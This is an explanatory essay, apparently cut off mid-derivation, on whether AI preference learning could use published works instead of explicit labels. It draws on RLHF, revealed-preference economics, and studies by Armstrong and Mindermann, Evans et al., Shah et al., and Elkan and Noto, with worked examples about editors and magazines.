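# Can the artifacts people chose to publish stand in for their preferences?

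## What would it mean to learn preferences from published work?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers train an AI system on people's choices so that it acts on what those choices suggest people want. Developers usually collect the choices for this purpose, for example by paying someone to read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. A judgment collected for training is called an explicit label. But people also make choices for reasons unrelated to AI training. They publish some of their stories and not others, magazines print a few of the stories they receive, and libraries keep some magazines and discard the rest. An artifact is a work that someone made and could publish, such as a story, photograph, paper, song or program, and a corpus is a collection of artifacts used as data. The question is whether an AI system could learn what people prefer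 from a corpus when nobody has labelled which works are better.

Learning preferences from published work is appealing partly because human labels are expensive. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of getting the most out of them at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract costs about $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over some six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a good part of the early ones. The labels are also narrow. For the most popular models, professional workers produce them on the job, under instructions, and each label covers a handful of answers to one prompt. The "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, as Lambert points out, and all of them may be wrong.

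Many newer teams replace human labels with another AI system's judgments. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and saw the same move towards synthetic data. They worry that it could close off other ways for people to contest the values that go into a model. They also found that most of the papers never define "values" and use "preferences" as a stand-in. If the move towards synthetic data continues, published work may become one of the main ways human choices still enter training.

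Before using any labels, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Models therefore already learn from published work, but this stage teaches them to imitate it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model ought to know about it, but nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers on the subject. Learning preferences would mean identifying which parts of the published work people want more of, and imitation alone doesn't do that.

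### How labels train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks one. The developer then assumes that behind the pick lies a reward function, a rule that gives each output a number, higher for what people prefer. The answer with the higher number wins more often, though not every time. How often depends on the gap, and the usual assumption about this is the Bradley-Terry formula:

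P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B. If they are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, about 95%.

Nobody can observe r directly, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. This network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ turns a gap in reward into a probability. The reward model can then score answers nobody has read. The developer uses those scores for reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from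 where it started, since the reward model is only accurate on text like its training text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. It trains the language model directly to make winning answers more probable and losing ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO has the same objective as RLHF because each reward function has a corresponding best model, and one can calculate the reward from that model's probabilities.

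Two features of this formula matter for published work. First, it uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both gives the same result, so the labels can rank answers but can't show whether any of them is good. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about image generators in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, where people often choose between two flawed pictures and the winner still has visible defects. Second, every comparison needs a rejected answer, which a published story doesn't come with.

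### From draft to dataset

Suppose a writer has three finished stories and sends one to a magazine. She chose to do that rather than send one of the other two, revise for another month, try a different magazine or keep the story to herself. A menu is the set of options a person chooses from, and hers includes things that no one else will ever see.

The editor who accepts the story is a gatekeeper, meaning a person or body that accepts or rejects works. She chooses from that month's submissions and has a fixed number of pages to fill. If she has already bought three ghost stories, she may turn down a fourth that she likes better than the story she prints.

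The magazine puts the story on a website, where software ranks it against everything else the site could show a given visitor at that moment. No one at the company has to have read it. Staff made their choice earlier, when they decided what the ranking should maximise, such as clicks. Readers can then vote the story up, ignore it or leave, but only if the ranking shows it to them, so a story on the ninth page will get few votes however good it is.

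Later an archive saves a copy. The archivist decided what to keep within limits of money, storage and permission, and probably made that decision for the whole site rather than for this story.

The last person to choose is the one who builds a training dataset, selecting sources and the filters to apply to them. In the *Order on Fair Use* in Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a copyright suit by three authors against the company that makes the Claude models, the judge described how Anthropic gathered pirated and purchased books into a central library, then copied various subsets into "data mixes" for training. Anthropic also kept books in the library after deciding not to train on them, so it chose what to keep separately from what to train on. According to MBHB's *Pirates of the Claudeibbean*, a law firm's commentary on the order, Anthropic acknowledged that it picked the plaintiffs' books for their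 stylistic quality and compelling composition.

The candidate pool is the full set of works from which someone chose what to publish or keep. A work's selection probability is the chance that it ends up in the corpus, found by multiplying the chances at each step. Suppose a writer sends out half of what she finishes, an editor takes one submission in fifty, an archive saves four-fifths of what the magazine prints, and a dataset builder uses a quarter of the archive. Then one finished draft in 500 reaches the corpus. A lenient editor and a very picky dataset builder could produce the same figure, and someone who has only the corpus couldn't tell the two situations apart. The ranking and the votes might not affect the selection probability at all, unless the archivist or the dataset builder looked at them.

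### Whose preferences?

The "people" who preferred the works in a corpus fall into at least three groups, which often want different things. Authors choose what to make and release. Selectors (editors, platform staff, archivists and dataset builders) decide which works to publish, promote, keep or include. Audiences choose what to read, finish, buy or recommend.

A famous novelist who owes a magazine a story might send in one she knows is weak. The editor agrees that it is weak but prints it because the novelist's name on the cover sells copies. Readers buy the issue and give up on the story after a page. In a corpus, this story looks just like one that its author was proud of, its editor fought for and its readers loved. Selectors also often choose on behalf of others. An editor may accept a story because she guesses that subscribers will enjoy it, so her acceptance is indirect evidence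 of their preferences and fairly poor evidence of her own.

Some of this confusion clears up when the corpus comes with found judgments, which people made for their own purposes and left on record, such as acceptances, prizes, votes and citations. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has probably the largest collection across creative fields, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in fields from mathematics to jokes. The researchers used found judgments because people also learn a field's norms from them. A young academic, for example, watches which papers get accepted and which win prizes. The collection separates the verdicts of gatekeepers, the picks of experts who choose a few winners from a large pool, and the votes of a community. For short fiction, the verdicts include book deals and post removals by moderators,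 the expert picks include magazine selections and awards, and the community votes include follower counts and 5.7 million upvotes on some 96,000 stories. The collection therefore covers the preferences of selectors and audiences separately, but not those of writers, since nobody recorded which of their own drafts they liked best.

Found judgments also supply the losing side of a comparison. A developer can pair a story that got 900 votes with one that got 12, treat the first as the winner, and put the pair into the Bradley-Terry formula. No reader compared those two stories, and they may have been posted on different days to different audiences, so the pair is weaker evidence of people's preferences than a paid label. A corpus of published works alone contains only winners, because nobody kept the rivals they beat. To learn from it, a developer must either create the losing examples or find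 a method that doesn't need them. Claims about learning preferences "without labels" can refer to either situation, but they are far more ambitious when only the published works are available.

### The optimistic claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the best-known case for optimism. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that machines should begin uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from human behaviour, on the assumption that choices relate to preferences "in some (possibly very complicated) way". He uses "preferences" very broadly. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, your preference is the one you would pick, which is a much broader judgment than choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

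He thinks this can work partly because the evidence is so plentiful. Besides direct observation, machines can draw on books, films and broadcasts, nearly all of them about "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". Even Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley give some idea of what people wanted. He had made the same point in an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he expected the technology for building models of human values from these records to arrive long before superintelligent AI. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he extended the point to novels, from which people learn about one another by following the choices characters make. A machine could form a general starting estimate of human preferences from books and then correct it for the individual in front of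 it, such as a vegan who voted for Trump.

Russell wants the machine to infer people's motives from their behaviour, not copy the behaviour. His example is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't cover university for his children. A machine that watches him should learn how much he wants his children to be educated, and then help with that in a way that hurts nobody. Russell admits that this is hard with written sources, which include propaganda, fiction and the ravings of lunatics. The machine should treat each text as a move in a game by someone who may have reasons to mislead, and never simply as a statement of fact. In the essay he adds that people are irrational and weak-willed (the loser of a chess game did not lose on purpose) and that robots will probably need much better cognitive models of humans to learn from them. That is a lot to require, but without some account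 of why a person wrote something, the same page fits too many different motives.

Russell's argument is also about what works contain. An unpublished novel would serve his purpose about as well as a bestseller, because its characters make choices too, so publication itself adds no evidence. Publication comes closer to mattering in a second kind of evidence that Russell describes, "the way we have made the world". A visitor to an empty house could learn a good deal about people's preferences from the carpets on the floors and the vases in the middle of tables, where they are less likely to fall. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it in small simulated environments. In one illustration, a robot enters a room where a person has been moving around a fragile vase. Because the vase is still whole,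 the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

One could also see a library as a state of the world that people arranged to their liking. The robot can infer that the person wanted the vase intact because it can work out what else the person might have done, such as taking the shorter route and knocking it over. To make a similar inference from a shelf of books, it would need to know about the drafts and submissions that never reached the shelf.

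Chen and colleagues argue that real images "implicitly reflect human judgments of visual quality and semantic coherence" because they result from selection and curation. On that premise, they trained image generators without any human comparisons. They don't say whose judgments these are. A photographer deletes the blurred shots, a website rejects the dull ones, and a dataset builder filters the rest. This hardly matters for sharpness and sensible anatomy, because nearly everyone involved wants the same thing. But where the photographer, the website and the viewers would disagree, for instance about subject or mood, we can't tell from the premise whose preference the surviving images reflect.

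## When does a choice reveal a preference?

Since the 1930s, economists have studied what we can infer about people's preferences from their choices. They used to explain purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a good, which nobody could measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that this explanation had become circular. People buy what gives them utility, and we know it gives them utility because they buy it. He proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper picks one thing when she could have had another, her choice reveals a preference for the first.

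Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, but according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), his successors ended up with tools for calculating utility functions from choices. A utility function is the economist's version of a reward function, so revealed-preference theory is the natural place to look for what must accompany a published work before anyone can infer a preference from it.

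### Choices from known menus

Samuelson's condition for consistent choice, the weak axiom, is that someone who chooses x when y is available should not, at another time, choose y when x is available. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) describe in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* how Hendrik Houthakker extended this condition to chains of choices in 1950, creating the strong axiom. An editor who picks story A over B, B over C and C over A satisfies the weak axiom because she has never reversed herself on any pair, but no ranking of the three stories fits her choices. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that an economist could observe what a consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption and worked with a finite list of purchases, such as a pile of receipts.

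His condition now goes by the name of the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it in terms of prices. Write p for the prices in some period and x for the goods the person bought, so that p·x is what she paid. Her purchase in period t reveals a preference over her purchase in period s if the other goods would have cost no more at the time:

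p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·x_s

A purchase reveals a strict preference over other goods the buyer could have chosen if those goods would have cost less. A list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads back to where it began. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP allows ties.

Take a librarian who spends $50 a month on novels and poetry.

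| | Price of a novel | Price of a poetry book | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other month's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $10 | $5 | 4 novels, 2 poetry | $50 | $40 |
| April | $5 | $10 | 2 novels, 4 poetry | $50 | $40 |

In March she could have bought April's books and had $10 left for another novel. She didn't, so if she likes having more books, she prefers March's purchase to April's. In April she could have bought March's books and had $10 left for more poetry, so she also prefers April's purchase to March's. Her taste may have changed between the two months, or she may have made a mistake, but she can't have been following one stable preference.

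Afriat's theorem is that cycles like this are the only way to fail. If a list of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function explains all of it. To find one, look for a number u_t for each purchase (its utility) and a positive number λ_t (roughly, the value of an extra dollar at the time) such that every pair of purchases satisfies

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

A computer can check this quickly even for long lists, and we can check the librarian's case by hand. Each month, the books she passed over cost $10 less than the ones she bought, so the two inequalities are u_April ≤ u_March − 10λ_March and u_March ≤ u_April − 10λ_April. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −10(λ_March + λ_April), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

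A shopper fails the test if she contradicts herself even once, so economists also measure how badly she fails. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes Afriat's index, which is based on how far a shopper's budgets must shrink before her contradictions disappear. A consistent shopper scores 1. The librarian scores 0.8, because each month the books she passed over would have cost 80% of what she spent.

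Passing the test usually doesn't identify a shopper's exact preferences, because many different utility functions fit the same purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues also point out that a person who is indifferent between all goods passes with every possible dataset, because nothing she buys is ever worse than the alternatives. Economists exclude her by assuming that a shopper could always improve her purchase a little, usually by having slightly more of something.

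That assumption is hard to apply to stories, which don't come in fractional quantities. But prices matter to the theory mainly because they determine which options are available. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) records each choice with the set of options it came from, and tests for cycles in much the same way. The paper also extends Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem, which uses a stricter idea of what it means to explain a choice. In Richter's version, the chosen options are exactly the best ones, so everything the chooser rejected was worse. This rules out total indifference without assuming anything about quantities, but it fits publishing poorly, because an editor with room for ten stories may turn away two that she likes just as much as the ones she prints.

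### The missing menu

Suppose the librarian's invoices burn and only the books survive. The library owns six novels and six volumes of poetry, and nobody can tell that she ever contradicted herself. A corpus of published works usually has the same gap. We can see what somebody picked, but not what else they could have picked or how much money, time or effort it would have taken. The resources required matter as much as the options. Because a novel takes years and a short post takes minutes, someone who would much rather have written a novel may publish only posts.

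If we place no restriction on the menus people chose from, a corpus fits every possible ranking of works, even one with spam at the top and *Middlemarch* at the bottom. For any ranking, we can suppose that each published work was chosen from a menu containing only that work and others ranked below it. (For *Middlemarch*, we can suppose that George Eliot had nothing else to publish.) Everyone then chose the highest-ranked work available, so the ranking fits the whole corpus. The reverse ranking fits just as well if we change the imagined menus to match. Collecting more works won't help, because we can invent a menu for each new one.

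Nearly every author can choose to publish nothing, so we can usually infer that an author preferred publishing a work to leaving it unpublished. We can't infer that the author preferred it to another work, and one author's standard for publishing may be far lower than another's. The preference is also about the act of publishing, including the fee, the credit and the relief of being done with the work. For example, a scientist might submit a paper she finds dull because her grant is about to end.

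Even if we know which options a person had, we can't infer her preferences from her choices if her utility function could be arbitrarily complicated. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may get more utility from an apple than from an orange, but a utility function that assigns one to exactly this sequence of purchases and zero to any other fits equally well. That function is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow. To predict new choices, we have to assume that preferences have some structure, for example that they depend on a modest number of features such as genre and length.

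A corpus also reflects the choices of many people. Economists faced the same problem with households, which they traditionally modelled as single shoppers. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, household purchases frequently failed the tests that follow from this model, and researchers moved to models in which family members have separate preferences and bargain over what to buy. Two librarians who took turns, one fond of novels and the other of poetry, could have made the purchases in the table above even if each chose consistently. So if the choices behind a magazine contradict one another, the reason may be that its staff disagreed.

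### Partial knowledge of the menu

The argument that any ranking fits depends on complete freedom to invent menus, and in practice we often know something about them. In *The Structure of Random Utility Models* (1977), the economist Charles Manski treated the menu as one more unknown with its own probability. The chance of seeing someone choose an item is then a sum over the menus she might have had:

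P(item) = sum over menus of P(menu) × P(item, given that menu)

A hypothetical magazine prints one story a month. Its editor receives ghost stories every month but sea stories in only half of the months. When she has both, she picks the sea story 80% of the time. Over the years, 40% of the stories she prints are sea stories and 60% are ghost stories, so anyone who counts the printed stories will conclude that she prefers ghost stories.

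We can't correct this mistake from the count alone. If sea stories had arrived every month, the same 40% would mean that she preferred ghost stories. But suppose an old assistant remembers that sea stories arrived in at most six months out of ten. The editor must then have picked one at least two-thirds of the time when she could (0.4 divided by 0.6), so she prefers sea stories. We can conclude this without knowing what arrived in any particular month. This is encouraging for anyone working with a corpus, since rough facts about what usually came in are much easier to get than complete records of submissions.

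A list of submissions may still include some the editor didn't consider. She may have read only the first page of some and never opened others. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay dealt with this in *Revealed Attention* (2012). Their only assumption about what people notice is that removing an option a person overlooked doesn't change which others she notices.

Say the editor has stories A, B and C and picks A. Before she can print it, the author of B withdraws that story because another magazine has taken it. The editor looks through the pile again and picks C. Her choices violate the weak axiom, because she chose A when C was available and then C when A was available. If her attention is limited, though, we can still infer that she preferred A to B. Had she overlooked B, its withdrawal would not have changed her choice, so she must have noticed B when she picked A. We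 can't tell whether she prefers A or C, because she may have overlooked C the first time or A the second.

This inference requires two menus that differ by one item. A magazine's back issues don't contain such pairs, but its submission log could, because writers send the same story to several places and withdraw it when one accepts. The log would still cover only submitted works, and a full account of the corpus would also need the selection probability of works that nobody submitted.

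### Duty, manners and mistaken beliefs

Some economists and philosophers doubt that choices reveal preferences, even when there is a perfect record of the options people had. Amartya Sen made the best-known case in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He argues that people sometimes act from commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If it doesn't affect you personally but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment, and your choice can go against your own welfare. For example, a scientist might publish an embarrassing failed experiment because her colleagues ought to know about it. An AI system would be wrong to conclude from this that she enjoys reading about her failures.

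Sen also pointed out that sensible people can break the axioms. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take the same apple if another one remains. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing. A menu can also give the chooser information about the options on it. An editor who receives one polished story from an unknown writer may print it. If the writer sends ten more the same week, she may suspect that a machine wrote them all and print none, including the one she would have printed on its own.

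The usual reply is to describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" is a different option from "taking an apple when others remain", so the guest never contradicted himself. But this method can make anyone's choices consistent, because if the description of each option includes everything about the occasion, no option ever appears on two menus and no pattern of choices could violate the axioms. The reply works only if there is some limit on which differences count, and that limit has to come from outside the choices, from an understanding of what people care about.

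The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that inferring a preference from a choice also requires knowing what the chooser believed. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who ignores her belief will conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful and will probably be wrong about what she eats next. Similarly, an academic may publish a paper in a worthless journal that she mistakes for a respected one, and the publication record will show only that an expert chose that journal.

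*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts part of this. Thoma grants that the theory has to refer to mental states when it describes the options between which a person chose. Sam, for example, chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado. Once we describe the options as the chooser saw them, Thoma argues, preferences can still be just patterns in choices, and economists can keep their usual methods. In later work she adds an argument against treating preferences as mental states. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. A single consistent preference that covers both days must be about things like "tea before an important meeting". People rarely form such detailed attitudes before choosing a drink.

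Thoma values her view partly because it lets economists stay out of arguments about psychology. Beck replies that they can do this and still treat preferences as mental states. They only need to define a preference by what it does, such as combining with beliefs to produce choices, and can leave open how the brain does it. He also repeats an older objection that if a preference for the vegetarian dish is just a pattern of choosing it, the preference can't explain why anyone chose it.

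Hausman and Thoma agree on the most important point for published works, that interpreting a choice requires knowing how the chooser saw her options. A corpus rarely includes this information. They disagree about what to call the result, which matters more for explaining choices than for only predicting the next one. An AI system meant to help people needs to explain choices as well as predict them, because it will meet situations in which a person's old pattern of choices no longer serves them.

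### Preference or mistake?

Sam's spoonful of wasabi is an easy case because we know what went wrong. Usually an observer has to work out both people's preferences and their mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate the two.

The proof models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The proof assumes that she knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than a corpus would tell her. Yet any reward function fits, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Whatever the observer then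 does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

This wouldn't be alarming if the strange explanations were also complicated. Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that helps here, taking the complexity of an explanation to be the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

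- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly irrational.

One can write any of these by adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour. A believable explanation needs much more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every believable explanation also has an alternative that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them. For example, an editor who loves every story she prints would produce the same magazine as one who hates them all but always acts against her preferences.

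The result has two weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proof assumes a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. The claim that believable explanations are complex is a conjecture that the paper supports with examples but doesn't prove. The evil twin doesn't depend on that conjecture, though, and is enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from what she wants to avoid.

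People can still judge each other's preferences, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine would need some too, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown that a few assumptions about how people choose can be enough to infer a lot about their preferences. They assumed that people mostly choose what they expect to be best, with some random error, but may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They modelled temptation with a standard formula that multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes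 $100 now instead. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110, but she changes her mind a month later, when she can have the $100 immediately.

Their computer model infers preferences from the routes simulated people take through a small town to find lunch. In one case, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. This is an odd route if she had wanted a donut all along, because another donut shop was closer to her starting point. Under the model, she either acts very randomly or prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation. In another test, someone chooses donuts twice and the café once, taking a long detour around the donut shop to reach the café. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a model that doesn't account for temptation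 infers a preference for donuts.

The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 human volunteers, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This near-even split doesn't establish that the café is the right answer, but hardly anyone would have given that answer if people inferred preferences by counting choices. In a separate experiment, 120 volunteers who already knew the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for her odd routes.

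This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The researchers made a mild normative assumption when they left out of their model anyone who wants to avoid everything she chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more practical concern, that a model with a list of human failings will draw wrong conclusions about people whose failing isn't on the list. They suggest replacing the list with the single principle that people make good use of limited time and attention. This principle would predict many biases at once and might also exclude the evil twin. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply.

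People often publish things because they gave in to temptation. For example, someone might write a furious post at midnight and delete it at breakfast, after an archive has saved a copy. A system that treated every post as a considered choice would conclude that she likes to be furious in public. If it also had a record of the deletion, it could make the same kind of inference as Evans and colleagues' model and conclude that she would rather not have posted.

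### Reconstructing the menu

Where nobody recorded the menu, one can sometimes work it out from knowledge of how the world works. This is the idea behind the algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, the study in which a robot learns from an unbroken vase. The robot arrives after a person called Alice has been acting for some time, and it sees only the state in which she left things. For a candidate reward function, it considers every path that Alice could have taken, assuming that she usually but not always picked good actions. It adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in the state it sees:

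P(state, given reward) = sum over paths that end in that state of P(path, given reward)

It then adjusts the reward function until this total is as large as possible. The paths that Alice didn't take serve as her menu.

Shah and colleagues tried this in five small grid worlds and compared their robot with one that followed its instructions literally and two that avoided making changes. In one world, the robot had no instructions and found a basket of two apples near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples and began to pick them, which none of the other robots did. In another, Alice had put one of her two batteries into a toy train. The robot correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, and later put in the second battery. But it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because using one up to run a train looks almost the same as wanting to get rid of it. A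 system that learned from scientific papers could make a similar mistake about grant applications.

The robot failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She had no reason to go near it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked through it. The robot did better when the researchers hid Alice's starting point, because it then had to consider routes on which she would have met the vase. The same limit applies to publishing. If nobody ever sent a magazine's editor a story in Basque, we can't infer anything about her taste from the fact that the magazine has never printed one.

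The robot also needs to know how long Alice had been at work. Two apples in a few minutes suggest that she wanted apples, but two in a whole day suggest that she hardly cared about them. When the researchers had the robot overestimate the time, it became worse at inferring what Alice wanted done, though it still avoided breaking things. The same problem arises with two stories by an unknown author, who may have been devoted to writing but died young, or may have had a long life and little interest in writing.

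Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they told the robot exactly how its world worked and which features could matter, and that the worlds were small enough for it to list every possible state. Without knowing how its world worked, the robot would struggle to tell what Alice had arranged from what had simply happened. To learn from a library, it would need to know how people write, submit, reject and lose things. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with any instruction to change something. The researchers dealt with this conflict by simply adding the inferred reward to the reward for following the instruction. People also like some things that nobody arranged, such as oxygen in the air, and the algorithm would never learn that they want them.

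Their experiments had only one Alice, whereas many people with different goals arrange a real house or library. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting what the robot infers into the tasks that differ from person to person and the conditions that everyone respects, such as not breaking vases, but they left this for future work. In a library, the shared conditions might include legible print and pages in the right order, while the choice between ghost stories and sea stories would depend on the person.

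## Can a reward function be recovered from published works alone?

The robot that worked out what Alice wanted could consider every path she might have taken. Nobody can list everything a magazine might have printed, but a count of what reached its editor would help a good deal. How common a kind of work is in a corpus depends on how much of it there was to choose from and how readily people chose it:

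corpus share = pool share × selection probability ÷ average selection probability

The pool share of a kind of work is its share of the candidate pool. The average covers the whole pool, so it is the same for every kind and only makes the shares add up to one. This selection equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever people's reasons for choosing.

Getting from a probability to a preference takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to many and makes a work's chance of selection proportional to exp(reward). Taking logarithms then gives

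reward = ln(corpus share ÷ pool share) + constant

The constant is the same for every kind of work, so it cancels when we compare two kinds. The assumption also rules out an editor who always acts against her preferences, a case that Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude using behaviour alone.

### Mysteries and elegies

Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions in a year and prints 70 of them.

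| | Mysteries | Elegies |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 800 | 200 |
| Printed | 40 | 30 |
| Share of submissions | 80% | 20% |
| Share of printed works | 57% | 43% |
| Acceptance rate | 5% | 15% |

The editor accepted elegies three times as readily as mysteries, but the back issues contain four mysteries for every three elegies, so someone who has only those issues will conclude that she prefers mysteries. The formula gives elegies an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10, which under Bradley-Terry means she would pick an elegy over a mystery three times out of four.

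The figure depends on the selection rule we assume. Selection probability can't stay proportional to exp(reward) as reward grows, because no probability exceeds one. If the editor accepts or rejects each piece separately, the log of the odds is a more natural measure, and the advantage is 1.21. The two measures are close when the magazine rejects nearly everything.

If we don't know how many of each were submitted, the 40 mysteries and 30 elegies the editor printed are compatible with any preference between the two. If 400 mysteries and 300 elegies had come in, she would have accepted a tenth of each and shown no preference. If 80 mysteries and 600 elegies had come in, she would have accepted half the mysteries and a twentieth of the elegies, showing a strong preference for mysteries. Each printed count is the number of submissions multiplied by the acceptance rate, so the counts alone can't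 separate supply from preference.

Now suppose that poets wrote 400 elegies that year and submitted only half of them, while the mystery writers submitted everything. The 30 published elegies are then 7.5% of those written, against 5% for mysteries, so the advantage of elegies, measured across all written work, falls to ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Both figures are correct, but 1.10 measures only the editor's choices, while 0.41 also includes the poets'. Because the chances at each step multiply, their logarithms add, and the poets' submitting only half contributes ln 0.5, or −0.69. If they had written 600 elegies and still submitted only 200, the combined advantage would be zero.

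We can't easily tell whose preference the 0.41 measures. Poets may have kept elegies back because they were too private or because they expected a rejection, and neither reason means that they liked the poems less. The editor's 1.10 may also reflect more than her preference for elegies. If the poets sent in the better half of their work, she was comparing selected elegies with unselected mysteries, and may have accepted more elegies because they were better examples of their kind. To find out, we would need a measure of quality within each kind, which submission counts don't include.

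### When only the good examples are known

Machine-learning researchers often have a list of things that belong to a class but no list of things that don't. They call this positive and unlabelled data. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) describe a database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They wanted to find proteins that its curators had missed. They say that a biologist asked for proteins that don't belong in the database could only answer "all other proteins", which would include some that do belong.

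Published works look similar if a work counts as positive when people would want it and as selected when someone has published it. An unpublished work may then be one nobody would want, or one people would want but nobody chose to publish.

Elkan and Noto's method starts with a deliberate mistake. It trains a classifier to tell the selected items from all the others, as if all the others were negative. For an item x, the classifier estimates the chance that someone selected it. They then assume that the selected positives are a random sample of all positives, so that every positive has the same chance c of selection. Since only positives ever get selected,

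P(selected | x) = P(positive | x) × c

Dividing the classifier's output by c therefore gives the chance that an item is positive. Averaging the classifier's outputs over some selected items that it didn't train on gives an estimate of c. In a simulated example, 20 such items gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. Someone who only wants to rank items doesn't need to estimate c, because dividing every output by the same number leaves the order unchanged. In the protein data, the researchers knew from earlier manual work that 348 of the 4,906 unlabelled records were positives. Their methods did better on this data than the best previous one.

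Published works are far from a random sample of the works people would want. If they were, a developer with a stock of unpublished writing could use this method to rank anything. Suppose exactly half of the magazine's submissions were good, 400 mysteries and 100 elegies, and the editor prints 30 elegies because the owner reserves 30 places for verse. She has then printed 10% of the good mysteries and 30% of the good elegies. A developer using the method would conclude that an elegy is three times as likely to be good as a mystery, when the two are equally likely.

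In their survey of the field, Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), the chance that a positive item with features x gets selected. The make-up of the selected items then follows

share among selected positives = share among all positives × e(x) ÷ c

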